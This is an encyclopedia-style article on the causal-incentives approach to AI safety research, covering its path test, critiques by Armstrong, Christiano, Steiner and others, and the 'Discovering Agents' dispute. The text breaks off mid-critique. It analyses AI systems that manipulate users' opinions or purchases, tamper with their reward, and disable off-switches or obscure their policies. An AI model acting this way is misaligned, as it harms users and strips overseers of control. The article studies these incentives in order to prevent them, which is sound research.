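# Criticisms of Tom Everitt's causal-incentives approach and his group's responses

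## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

The causal-incentives approach is a method in AI safety research for working out what an AI system has reason to find out, influence or tamper with. Its users draw a diagram of the system and its surroundings and infer these incentives from the arrows. Tom Everitt, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has developed the approach with various co-authors since 2019. It has drawn criticism for nearly as long, some of it from inside his group.

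Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, traces the work to conversations with Everitt in 2019 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre in Oxford, about whether Judea Pearl's theory of causation might apply to AI safety. In late 2020 the two founded what became the Causal Incentives Working Group, which FHI announced with members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The group wanted to predict, before a system is trained, when its objective and training scheme can together give it reasons to avoid correction, manipulate its users or interfere with its own learning. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that training schemes often create such reasons in ways that surprise their designers.

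That ambition is why the method ignores the system's internals. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the agent is clever enough to do what serves its objective. A chess program has an incentive to capture the enemy queen whatever its code looks like. If the assumption holds, designers can judge a whole training regime at once instead of testing each trained model it produces.

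### From causal graphs to influence diagrams

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, without loops, where an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows an example from Pearl in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm prompts a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand causes the call but doesn't cause a burglary. This is an intervention, which sets a variable, or changes how it comes about, from outside the system, and its effects follow only the direction of the arrows. Information can also travel against the arrows, since anyone who hears the alarm learns something about whether there is a burglar.

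The graph alone doesn't specify how sensitive the alarm is or how often burglaries happen, so the modeller has to add probabilities to represent these. Much of the method's appeal is how much it can show without them, because designers often know the rough structure of a situation but almost never know the probabilities.

Carey and colleagues, however, needed a richer object to define an incentive exactly, and they used Pearl's structural causal model, $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ contains the variables of interest. $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background noise term for each variable, and $P$ gives the probabilities of these terms, which are independent of one another. $F$ contains a function for each variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own noise term. All the randomness in the model therefore comes from the noise terms, and their values determine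 the value of every variable in $V$. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged.

Their running example is a lecturer who may put a lecture online. The choice affects students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. $A_l$ denotes the attendance that would follow if the lecture went online, and $T_{A_l}$ denotes the test result if the lecture stayed as it was but attendance were $A_l$. No lecturer could arrange this situation, but it isolates the part of the effect that runs through attendance. The definition of a control incentive depends on this kind of nested hypothetical.

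A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph in which the modeller marks some variables as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. A minimal example is a single step of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The state $S_1$ and the agent's action $A_1$ both affect the next state $S_2$, which determines the reward $R_2$. An arrow from $S_1$ to $A_1$ shows that the agent sees the state before it acts.

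A structural causal influence model adds noise terms and functions to the diagram for every variable except the decision. The decision is left open so that the agent can choose a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. A policy is optimal if it maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utilities.

### Response incentives and instrumental control incentives

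In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used older ideas from decision analysis to ask what an agent would gain if it could observe another variable or set one at will. But these gains can involve things the agent can do nothing about. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot would gain from an altitude reading even when the sensors are beyond repair. Carey and colleagues therefore introduced two narrower concepts, based on what the agent's actual decision can respond to and affect.

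There is a *response incentive* on a variable $X$ if, under every optimal policy, some intervention $do(X=x)$ changes the decision, meaning that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$ for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise. If even one optimal policy ignores $X$, there is no response incentive, because the agent can do as well as possible without responding to $X$.

Suppose the number of graduate students in a class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows this number. Then there is a response incentive on the number. There is none on student illness, which matters just as much, because the lecturer cannot learn of it in time. There is also none on the reviews of the lecturer's latest paper, which are known but irrelevant. For there to be a response incentive on $X$, the arrows in the diagram must lead from $X$ to something the agent observes, and that observation must still carry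 information about a utility that the decision can affect, given the agent's other observations and the decision itself.

Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. An AI system should respond to an instruction to shut down, but a system that screens job applicants should not respond to their gender. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing a protected attribute, such as race or gender, would leave the decision unchanged. Carey and colleagues prove that some optimal policy meets this standard if and only if there is no response incentive on the attribute.

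An *instrumental control incentive* concerns what the agent can use. Formally, there is one on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a situation $c$ that the agent may really find itself observing, and an alternative decision $d$, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid c] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid c].$$

The right side is the utility the agent expects when it follows its policy. The left side is the expected utility if $X$ alone responded as though the agent had chosen $d$, with the decision's other effects unchanged. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ matters to its utility. Either side may be larger, so the definition also covers an agent that would lose utility if it lost its present influence on $X$.

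In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the instrumental control incentive more plainly. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it by every other route. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if the first copy can affect utility. Testing for the incentive by giving the agent full control over $X$ would not work, because the chess program would again count as having an incentive to control a resignation it cannot bring about.

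The 2020 paper called this a control incentive. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Carey, Langlois and colleagues, renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means to an end from influence that arises as a side effect. The Causal Incentives Working Group treats the 2021 paper as replacing both the 2019 and 2020 versions, and it remains the standard statement of the theory.

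### The path test

Computing these expectations requires every function and probability in the model. The central result of the theory is that a much cheaper check often suffices. A diagram with one decision $D$ admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

In the one-step example, the path from $A_1$ to $R_2$ runs through $S_2$, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on $S_2$ and, trivially, on $R_2$. It has none on $S_1$, because no action can change the state that preceded it, even though a different first state might suit the agent better.

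The test is *sound*, which means that if the path is missing, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ is the same as $X$ and the two expectations agree. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility, changing $X$ cannot affect the utility, so the expectations agree again.

The test is also *complete*, meaning that where the path exists, at least one model with that diagram contains the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by building such a model. Every variable can take the values 0 and 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are set to 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If $X$ instead behaves as though the agent had chosen 0, the utility falls to 0, so the two expectations differ and the incentive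 is present.

A missing path rules the incentive out, provided the diagram is right, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the influence along some arrow may be too weak or too oddly shaped to matter. Carey describes completeness as meaning that the criterion rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone makes that possible. Paths without an incentive may be rare in practice. Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that almost all probability distributions on a causal graph have the dependences that the graph permits, and Everitt and colleagues thought that a similar result would likely hold for incentives, though their 2019 paper did not prove one.

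The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision because the definition compares two hypothetical situations while holding all the other functions in the model fixed. Another decision-maker, or the same agent at a later step, might change its policy between the two situations, and the comparison would miss this. A modeller can hold every decision but one fixed, but this is unrealistic where the others would adapt. Alternatively, the modeller can treat an agent's entire policy as one decision, but this works only with a single agent and no longer shows which of its choices an incentive applies to.

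Everitt and colleagues give a case in which the single-decision test misleads. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's utility is the score, and no path runs from the action through the state of the world to the score. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state, according to the test. But the critic learns to predict the actual reward, which depends on the state, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state.

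Researchers still use the test within these bounds. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method meant to stop systems from gaming their reward through multi-step plans. The agent optimises only for the short term, and an overseer's approval supplies the foresight. The paper analyses each action $a_i$ in its own single-decision diagram. An ordinarily trained agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. A MONA agent has one only on the state, reward and approval at step $i$, because its diagram contains no path to a utility through later states or rewards.

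### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

The example that did the most to make the method known, and later to attract criticism, is a system that chooses posts for a social media user. Carey and colleagues developed it in 2020, drawing on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system rewarded for clicks may do well by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict.

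In the diagram, the decision is which posts to show, and the system bases it on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect the number of clicks, which is the utility. Because a directed path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the clicks, the system may, by this test, have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Such an incentive could plausibly arise, for instance if some posts make people emotional and emotional users click more predictably.

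Removing either half of the path would remove the incentive. Designers cannot remove the first half, because posts will affect opinions whatever they do, but they can remove the second. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, where the prediction comes from the model of the user's original opinions. No arrow then leads from the influenced opinions to the utility, so by soundness the incentive is gone.

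A small example from the online discussion of this design shows how the change affects behaviour. The system picks five posts and shows them to the user one at a time. If the user clicks on a post, the next one appears; otherwise, the user leaves. The user clicks on any cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

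Five cat posts bring in $0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$ clicks on average. Five panda posts bring in no clicks 60% of the time and five clicks the other 40%, an average of 2.0. A system rewarded for actual clicks will therefore show pandas, and it will do so because they change the user. The redesigned system uses the original opinions, under which every panda post has a click probability of 0.4, so it values the panda sequence at $0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$ and shows cats.

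| Five posts about | Expected clicks, with the change of opinion | Expected clicks on the original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.0 | 0.66 |

The redesign loses the company about half the clicks it could have had. It also works only if the predictions are free of the influence they are meant to exclude. A predictor trained on ordinary click records would bring that influence back, because many users in those records were already fond of pandas from earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest a predictor that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that learns only from users who saw a single post. They also warn that if a proxy, some other variable that moves together with the user's opinions, lies on a path to the utility, the system may choose the same posts as before, even though the diagram shows no incentive on opinions.

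Critics have since raised three objections to this reasoning. First, the analysis needs a correct causal graph, which nobody has for most real systems, and even with one, an agent can still change a variable as a side effect. Second, the theorems describe optimal policies, and it is unclear how far the incentives of those policies govern the trained networks that developers deploy. Third, the modeller has to mark the decisions and utilities before the analysis can start, so whether a system counts as an agent may depend on the modeller's choices.

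## Objections to the incentive analysis and the replies, 2019 to 2021

### The modeller must know the causal graph

Everitt's group acknowledges that its method needs a correct causal graph. *Agent Incentives* states that the modeller must know the causal relationships between the variables, and adds that causal diagrams work poorly when those relationships change over time.

This is a demanding requirement, because every arrow is a claim about what an intervention would do, and watching a system run normally may never show whether that claim is true.

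Carey illustrates the difficulty with two tiny models. In both, the agent makes a decision $D$, which can be 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ copies it. The utility is $U = W + D$ in one model and $U = 2D$ in the other. In either model the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 2, and a complete record of decisions, values of $W$ and utilities would look the same.

The incentives on $W$ nevertheless differ. Let $W$ behave as though the agent had chosen 0, while the decision itself stays at 1:

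$$U = W + D \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{U}_{W_0} = 0 + 1 = 1, \qquad\qquad U = 2D \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{U}_{W_0} = 2.$$

In the model where $W$ contributes to the utility, the utility drops from 2 to 1, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $W$. The agent has no such incentive in the model where the utility depends on $D$ alone. To tell the models apart, an observer would have to set $W$ independently of $D$ and check whether the utility changed.

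*Agent Incentives* points out that its results on the value of information, meaning what an agent would gain by observing a variable, hold even if the arrows are not causal. Most of the other incentive concepts need causal arrows throughout the diagram.

The group has given two replies. The first is that designers often know the relevant arrows because they choose what the system observes and what goes into its reward. The second, from the group's 2021 progress report, is that nobody can infer incentives without knowing the causal relationships, so it is often impossible to manage with less information than a CID contains. Carey's pair of models supports this, since any method based only on behaviour would have to produce the same result for both.

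The appeal to design choices works best for arrows that lead into the utility. A designer who writes the reward function can check that users' later opinions are not among its inputs. But no design document will show whether posts change opinions, or whether the click records used to train a predictor already contain the effects of earlier posts. The claim that incentives cannot be inferred from less information shows that this information is necessary, but does not make it easier to get.

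### What the boxes leave out

Other early objections concerned the diagrams themselves. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and colleagues drew the main proposals for building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same notation, so that readers could compare the proposals' objectives and causal assumptions. They then asked for comments in an online forum for alignment researchers.

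Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, doubted that readers could learn much from the diagrams. Each box stands for a complicated function, and Steiner thought these functions usually hold far more information about a system than the connections between the boxes. People can also divide the same system into boxes in different ways, which makes comparisons unreliable. Steiner's example was the diagrams for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's preferences from their actions, and iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a slower but more capable process. Steiner had once tried a similar scheme for drawing value learning and found it wasn't worth the trouble outside a few standard cases.

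Everitt agreed that the modeller chooses how much to put in each box, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several rounds of splitting and merging. But he thought the mismatch Steiner had noticed came from the proposals themselves, because one says only that the AI somehow infers preferences, while the other specifies a fairly detailed training criterion. Everitt also defended the notation, saying that it has a formal meaning and that he had been unable to find one for the information-flow diagrams Steiner had considered.

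The effect of the choice of boxes depends on whether the modeller combines variables or leaves them out. Suppose that posts affect only a user's mood, that only the user's income affects purchases, and that a designer draws the whole user as a single box. The graph then has a path from the posts through the user to purchases, so the path test allows for an incentive that cannot exist. Separate boxes for mood and income would remove the path. Combining variables can therefore create false paths, which leave the modeller able to rule out fewer incentives, but it cannot hide a real path if the coarser graph is correct. Leaving a variable out is worse, because nobody can then use the diagram to check for an incentive on it.

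Everitt, Kumar and colleagues had written that agents in deployment appear to optimise the reward function from training. Another commenter, citing work by Evan Hubinger and others, replied that this is often false, so even a perfect method for inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour would often recover something other than the training objective. An agent trained in mazes with a green exit might learn to head for anything green. Everitt called this a fair point and said that the claim should probably be weaker.

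That concession affects the whole method because the theorems describe policies that are optimal for the utility in the diagram. If training produces an agent with some other objective, the diagram has the wrong utility, and a missing path to that utility no longer rules out an incentive.

The same commenter also challenged the paper's treatment of the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. This design is meant to remove the system's incentive to influence the world through its answers. But some automated process must score the unread answers, and the commenter asked why anyone should trust that process to resist manipulation or to measure the right quantity. The reply was that the argument holds only if the process does both.

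### Where the reward function ends

The choice of boxes in a causal diagram matters for safety in work on reward tampering, where an agent changes the source of its reward instead of doing its task. In 2019, Everitt, Ramana Kumar and Marcus Hutter proposed a remedy called current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent uses its current reward function to score every plan, including plans that would alter that function, so altering it brings no benefit.

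The remedy has two versions. In one, the agent ignores the fact that a change to its reward function would change its later behaviour. In the other, the agent takes this into account, which gives it a reason to protect its current reward function and perhaps to resist correction.

Two reviewers for an alignment research newsletter, Rohin Shah and a contributor who signed as Flo, discussed the proposal that year. Flo liked the causal analysis and wanted more like it, but doubted that the remedy was feasible because it seemed to need detailed knowledge of the rewards the agent would have received in other circumstances. The remedy also needs a sharp boundary between changing the reward function and changing the world in a way that happens to affect the reward. Flo expected that boundary to be very fuzzy in real problems.

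Shah agreed and pointed to the proposal's own example, a grid world inspired by *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words. There, the agent can move the word "Reward" so that rocks become rewarding. Everitt and the others counted this as tampering. Shah, who knew the game, would have called it a legitimate way to play.

The diagram cannot settle this disagreement, because drawing separate boxes for the reward function and the state of the world already requires deciding what counts as tampering. The boundary is clear enough in some software, where the reward code sits in a known place, but when the reward comes from a person's judgement, it is much harder to distinguish legitimately earning approval from tampering with the judge.

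A later version of the work compared current-RF optimisation with methods in which the agent must infer a hidden variable that it cannot influence, such as what its user really wants. The comparison clarified the drawbacks of each approach but did not make the fuzzy boundary any more precise. An agent that uses its current reward function lacks an incentive to learn a better one and may plan inconsistently over time, while the alternative requires the agent to infer something it never observes.

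### An incentive removed, a user still manipulated

In early 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made the most detailed criticism of this period. The redesigned recommender is rewarded for the clicks it would expect if users' opinions had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman argued that such a system may keep manipulating its users even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

Their example is a mobile game that makes money by selling items. The system chooses an opponent for each new player. If a new player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. The choice of opponent thus affects how the player ranks the items, and the ranking affects the payment, so there may be an instrumental control incentive on the ranking. To remove this incentive, the designers reward the system for *predicted* purchases and base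 the prediction on the player's original ranking.

But the prediction is supposed to hold everything else equal, and the diagram doesn't show what the other variables are. Armstrong and Gorman therefore add the player's knowledge of how to play, which the match also affects and which also influences purchases.

In a harmless version of the story, the player can buy a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword, and knows at the start that the two are equally good. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one the opponent carries, but only the flashy one distorts the player's ranking. Once the system uses the original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in either case, so it gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

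In a variant of the story, the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword. It is still no better than the longsword, but players use it differently. Players who lose to a mace learn something about fighting with maces but also come to overrate them, while those who lose to a longsword learn about swords and keep their original ranking. To evaluate the mace opponent, the redesigned system must predict what a player would buy after learning about maces but keeping the original ranking, and the story has no such players.

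The system's past data fit two explanations equally well. Perhaps players buy the item they rank highest, or perhaps they buy the item they have learned to use. The explanations agree about every player the system has seen, but they disagree about the case that matters:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's new knowledge | Ranking used | Prediction if the ranking drives purchases | Prediction if knowledge drives purchases |
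|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Original | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Original | Longsword | Mace |

If the system has learned the explanation based on knowledge, it expects to sell more maces by matching players with mace users. It then behaves exactly as it did before the redesign, and players get the same distorted ranking.

More data may not solve this. A few players might really keep their original ranking after losing to a mace, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and never notices how powerful the weapons are. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on that artist.

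This is consistent with the path test, since the redesigned system has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking, as the theorem states. It shows players the mace to affect their knowledge, and the ranking changes as a side effect. The underlying problem is the same as in Carey's two models, where $W$ always moves with $D$. Here the ranking always moves with knowledge, so in both cases ordinary data cannot show which of the two variables affects the outcome. This ambiguity misleads the human who draws the diagram in Carey's case and the system's own predictor in the game.

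Everitt called the argument "a great critique of one of our favorite CID concepts" and agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect even without a control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The group had just added "instrumental" to the concept's name for this reason. *Agent Incentives* accordingly states that the definition excludes side effects, even when every optimal policy affects a variable in the same way.

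Armstrong answered that the problem was "more dangerous than that". "Side effect" suggests an accidental disturbance, but the system in the game can learn to act as if it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. Everitt granted that there might be interesting subtleties here. The new name made the claim more accurate but did not fix the recommender.

Koen Holtman, who had worked on similar designs, suggested a partial repair. The designers could treat knowledge like the ranking, basing predictions on what the player knew before the match. They could do the same for any other variable through which the choice of opponent affects purchases. Each step would make the system worse at selling things, and Holtman noted that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same end. Even after these repairs, a predictor might attribute the extra sales directly to the choice of opponent,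 since that choice also varies with the ranking in all the data.

The group later introduced the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence is a means to the agent's goal or a side effect. The matchmaking system has an impact incentive on the ranking but no instrumental one. The broader concept describes the danger better, but a graph can rule out impact incentives for far fewer variables. An agent can affect a variable as a side effect even if no path leads from that variable to the utility. So if the decision matters to the agent at all, the graph can rule out impact incentives only on variables that the decision cannot affect.

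In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalised the recommender's redesign into *path-specific objectives*. The designers name a delicate variable $X$, such as a user's opinions, and train the agent to count only the effects of its actions that do not pass through $X$. In the simplest case, they choose a default decision $d_0$ and have the agent maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}_{X_{d_0}}],$$

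the utility it would get if $X$ always responded as though the agent had chosen $d_0$. This removes the reason to use $X$ as a tool. It protects $X$ only if actions aimed at other things are unlikely to harm it. It also leaves Armstrong and Gorman's problem in place, because with the longsword opponent as the default, the designers would again have to predict the purchases of someone who had learned about maces but kept the original ranking.

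### Christiano's doubts

In the spring of 2021, during *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, a forum user asked Christiano for his opinion of the whole research programme. Christiano is an alignment researcher who had helped make reinforcement learning from human feedback practical at OpenAI. He thought it was a good idea to apply this kind of analysis to deployed reinforcement learning systems, and valuable for researchers in that field to think formally about incentives. He had doubts, which he described as half-baked, about how much more the approach could do.

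Christiano expected most systems that people want to deploy to have some problematic control incentives. If so, developers could not use the analysis as a filter, because it would reject nearly everything. They would need to know in detail what the incentives are and how the agent responds to them, and might then not need a general framework. Christiano also thought that the method missed too many important incentives to guarantee safety. One example was a system that optimises another system's predictions about its own actions, which gives the two together an incentive to manipulate the world.

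Carey answered Christiano point by point, agreeing with the facts but drawing a more hopeful conclusion. Carey conceded that nobody could remove control incentives on every variable. The aim was to prove, for particular variables such as a shutdown button or a person's values, either how the incentive can be removed or why removing it is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof would also be useful, because it could justify putting resources into other approaches.

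The group already had a result of this kind, from Eric Langlois and Everitt's study of how learning algorithms respond when people override their actions or switch them off. Their diagrams imply that black-box optimisation, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward overall, has an incentive both to disable its off-switch and to obscure its policy. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best actions will follow, has an incentive to do neither. The related algorithm SARSA has an incentive to disable the switch if it learns from the action that a person substituted, but not if it learns from the action it had itself selected. Experiments in small grid worlds confirmed these predictions. In this case the designers do know the important arrows, because the algorithms' update rules determine them.

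On the need for more detail, Carey said that the group had privately discussed more specific statements, such as that a particular decision causes a shutdown button to take a particular value. These would be more useful for safety than knowing only that the decision affects the button. But they depend on the functions in the model as well as the arrows, so the path test cannot establish them. *Agent Incentives* likewise accepts that a graph alone cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

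Carey also agreed that the theory missed important incentives. The group was starting to study incentives that arise from side effects, and had not decided whether to consider them less dangerous than instrumental ones. Carey conceded that the group had not engaged much with safety problems over the previous year, partly because its projects had to fit into members' doctorates.

Everitt took up the example of one system optimising another's predictions. The multi-agent theory was intended for such cases. It still had some subtleties to work out, but Everitt was "pretty confident" that it would produce a good account. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues had announced an extension to several decisions and several agents. By 2021, the group had a foundation in game theory. In one example, a shop sets a price according to its stock, and a customer decides whether to buy. The customer might threaten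 to buy only at a discount, but the threat is empty because a customer who really wants the product will pay full price. The multi-agent diagram exposes the empty threat by showing that the customer's choice can be solved separately. The usual game tree cannot separate that choice because the customer doesn't know how much stock the shop has.

This gave the group a compact way to find equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, but it did not yet give them a multi-agent version of the path test. A longer treatment of causality in games followed in 2023. Progress on the general theory was slower. In 2024 Carey had new results about which observations can matter to a decision, and he described them as one step closer to a complete criterion. The group's fullest answer to Christiano's example came in 2022, from work that began with the question of which parts of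 a system are agents.

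## "Discovering Agents" and the dispute over what counts as an agent, 2022 to 2025

The path test works only after someone has marked the right variables as decisions and utilities. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and four colleagues, including Everitt, point out that modellers often just assume a causal model, and that a mistake at this stage carries over into the safety analysis. They propose an experimental procedure for deciding which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent.

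### Christiano's actor-critic case

One such mistake had come up in 2019, when Christiano privately questioned how reliable the incentive analysis was. The case was again the actor-critic system. The critic produces a list of scores $Q$, one for each possible action, and the actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$ and through it the reward $R$. The actor's utility is $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when the score matches the reward.

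A modeller might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and treat the action as an ordinary variable. The path test then shows no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward, because neither lies on the directed path from $Q$ to $W$. The theorem behind the test is correct, but applying it to this diagram gives false assurance, because the system as a whole does, in any practical sense, try to influence both the state and the reward.

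Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to how the diagram was marked. The action should be marked as a decision with $Y$ as its utility, so the correct diagram contains two agents. The path test covers only a single decision, so it cannot give the correct result for this diagram. They say that a concept of incentives for several agents still needs to be developed, and that it should capture the joint influence of actor and critic. In the meantime, a coarser diagram that leaves out some variables and treats actor and critic as one agent does show the incentive on the state and the reward.

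### The definition and the mouse

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Turning this into an experiment requires two kinds of variable. Each object-level variable $V$ represents a quantity in the modelled situation and has exactly one mechanism variable, $\tilde{V}$, which describes how $V$ depends on its causes. Many causal models assume that mechanisms are independent, but "Discovering Agents" allows arrows between mechanism variables and uses these arrows to identify agents.

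In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The object-level variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{X}$ represents the slipperiness $p$, and $\tilde{U}$ represents the cheese probability $q$.

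If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it goes left. Suppose an experimenter now lowers $q$ to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change over many rounds. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to the left. It also switches if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so treacherous that $p$ falls to 0.25.

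The first step is to find the graph's arrows. The experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule, $\tilde{D}$, responds to changes in both $\tilde{U}$ and $\tilde{X}$, so the graph gains the arrows $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$.

The next step separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it only uses. The experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, so the mouse's chance of eating is the same wherever it stands. The mouse then stops adapting to the slipperiness of the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ remains, because $U$ has no further effects to cut. It disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow *terminal*. It leads from the mechanism of a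 utility to the mechanism of a decision, so the procedure marks $U$ as the utility and $D$ as the decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes. Another is that the decisions and utilities of different agents form separate groups in the graph. The paper gives cases where this second assumption fails. For example, if a robot and the human it assists share a single utility, the procedure merges them into one agent.

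### The recommender diagram turns out to be ambiguous

Applied to the actor-critic system, the procedure finds both agents. Applied to the group's own redesigned recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks, it reveals a problem. The published diagram does not show how the designers obtained the predictor. If they trained it on past clicks, a change in the way posts affect opinions ($\tilde{H}_2$) changes the formula for predicted clicks ($\tilde{U}$), which in turn changes the system's policy:

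$$\tilde{H}_2 \to \tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}.$$

The recommender then adapts its posts to how posts change people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user. If the designers built the predictor differently, the first arrow may be absent, in which case the original conclusion still holds. The same object-level diagram fits both cases.

The paper concludes that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", and lists several of the group's other papers among the work affected. Its remedy is to trust the path test only when no arrows lead into the mechanism of any variable other than a decision. This goes further than the group's earlier concession about side effects, because a modeller who relies on the recommender diagram may draw the wrong conclusion even if every arrow in it is correct.

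### Frozen policies and inherited agency

Critics focused on the definition's implication that some systems count as agents only when combined with the process that created them. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, most policies learned by reinforcement learning would change only if developers retrained them. A frozen policy, meaning a trained network whose weights no longer change, is therefore generally not an agent unless its training process is included. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but developers usually deploy the frozen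 policy alone.

Carey raised a more basic difficulty in the comments on the forum post announcing *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022). The definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level and mechanism variables, but the paper doesn't explain how to do this for a physical system. One would have to know what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

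Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on such a division, but said that repeated games provide a natural one. Appendix B of the paper shows this for a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option $X$ and receives a reward $U$. Its policy in the second round depends on the first round's choice and reward. The modeller removes those two variables from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{X}$, and the procedure correctly marks $X$ as a decision and $U$ as a utility. The modeller needs to know only the object-level variables of the repeated game.

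This is a good answer for a bandit or for a mouse that returns to the same grid. It helps less with the ant, because the modeller must first decide what counts as a round and what the ant could have learned from earlier ones.

On Carey's examples, Everitt replied that a spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He therefore saw the reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and he said the same of the ant. He also wanted to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify, because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not. Everitt described these thoughts as half-developed. Without such a concept, almost any product of design or natural selection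 can count as part of an agent if the modeller includes enough of its history.

### Is it an empirical method?

In a long critique, Roman Leventov denied that the paper had produced a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. He argued that if a modeller can observe a mechanism only through its object-level variable and cannot intervene on it, the mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination. He thought it would be better to treat the mechanism as a belief, held by the modeller or by the mouse. The arrow should then run from the object-level variable to the mechanism, because observation shapes the belief.

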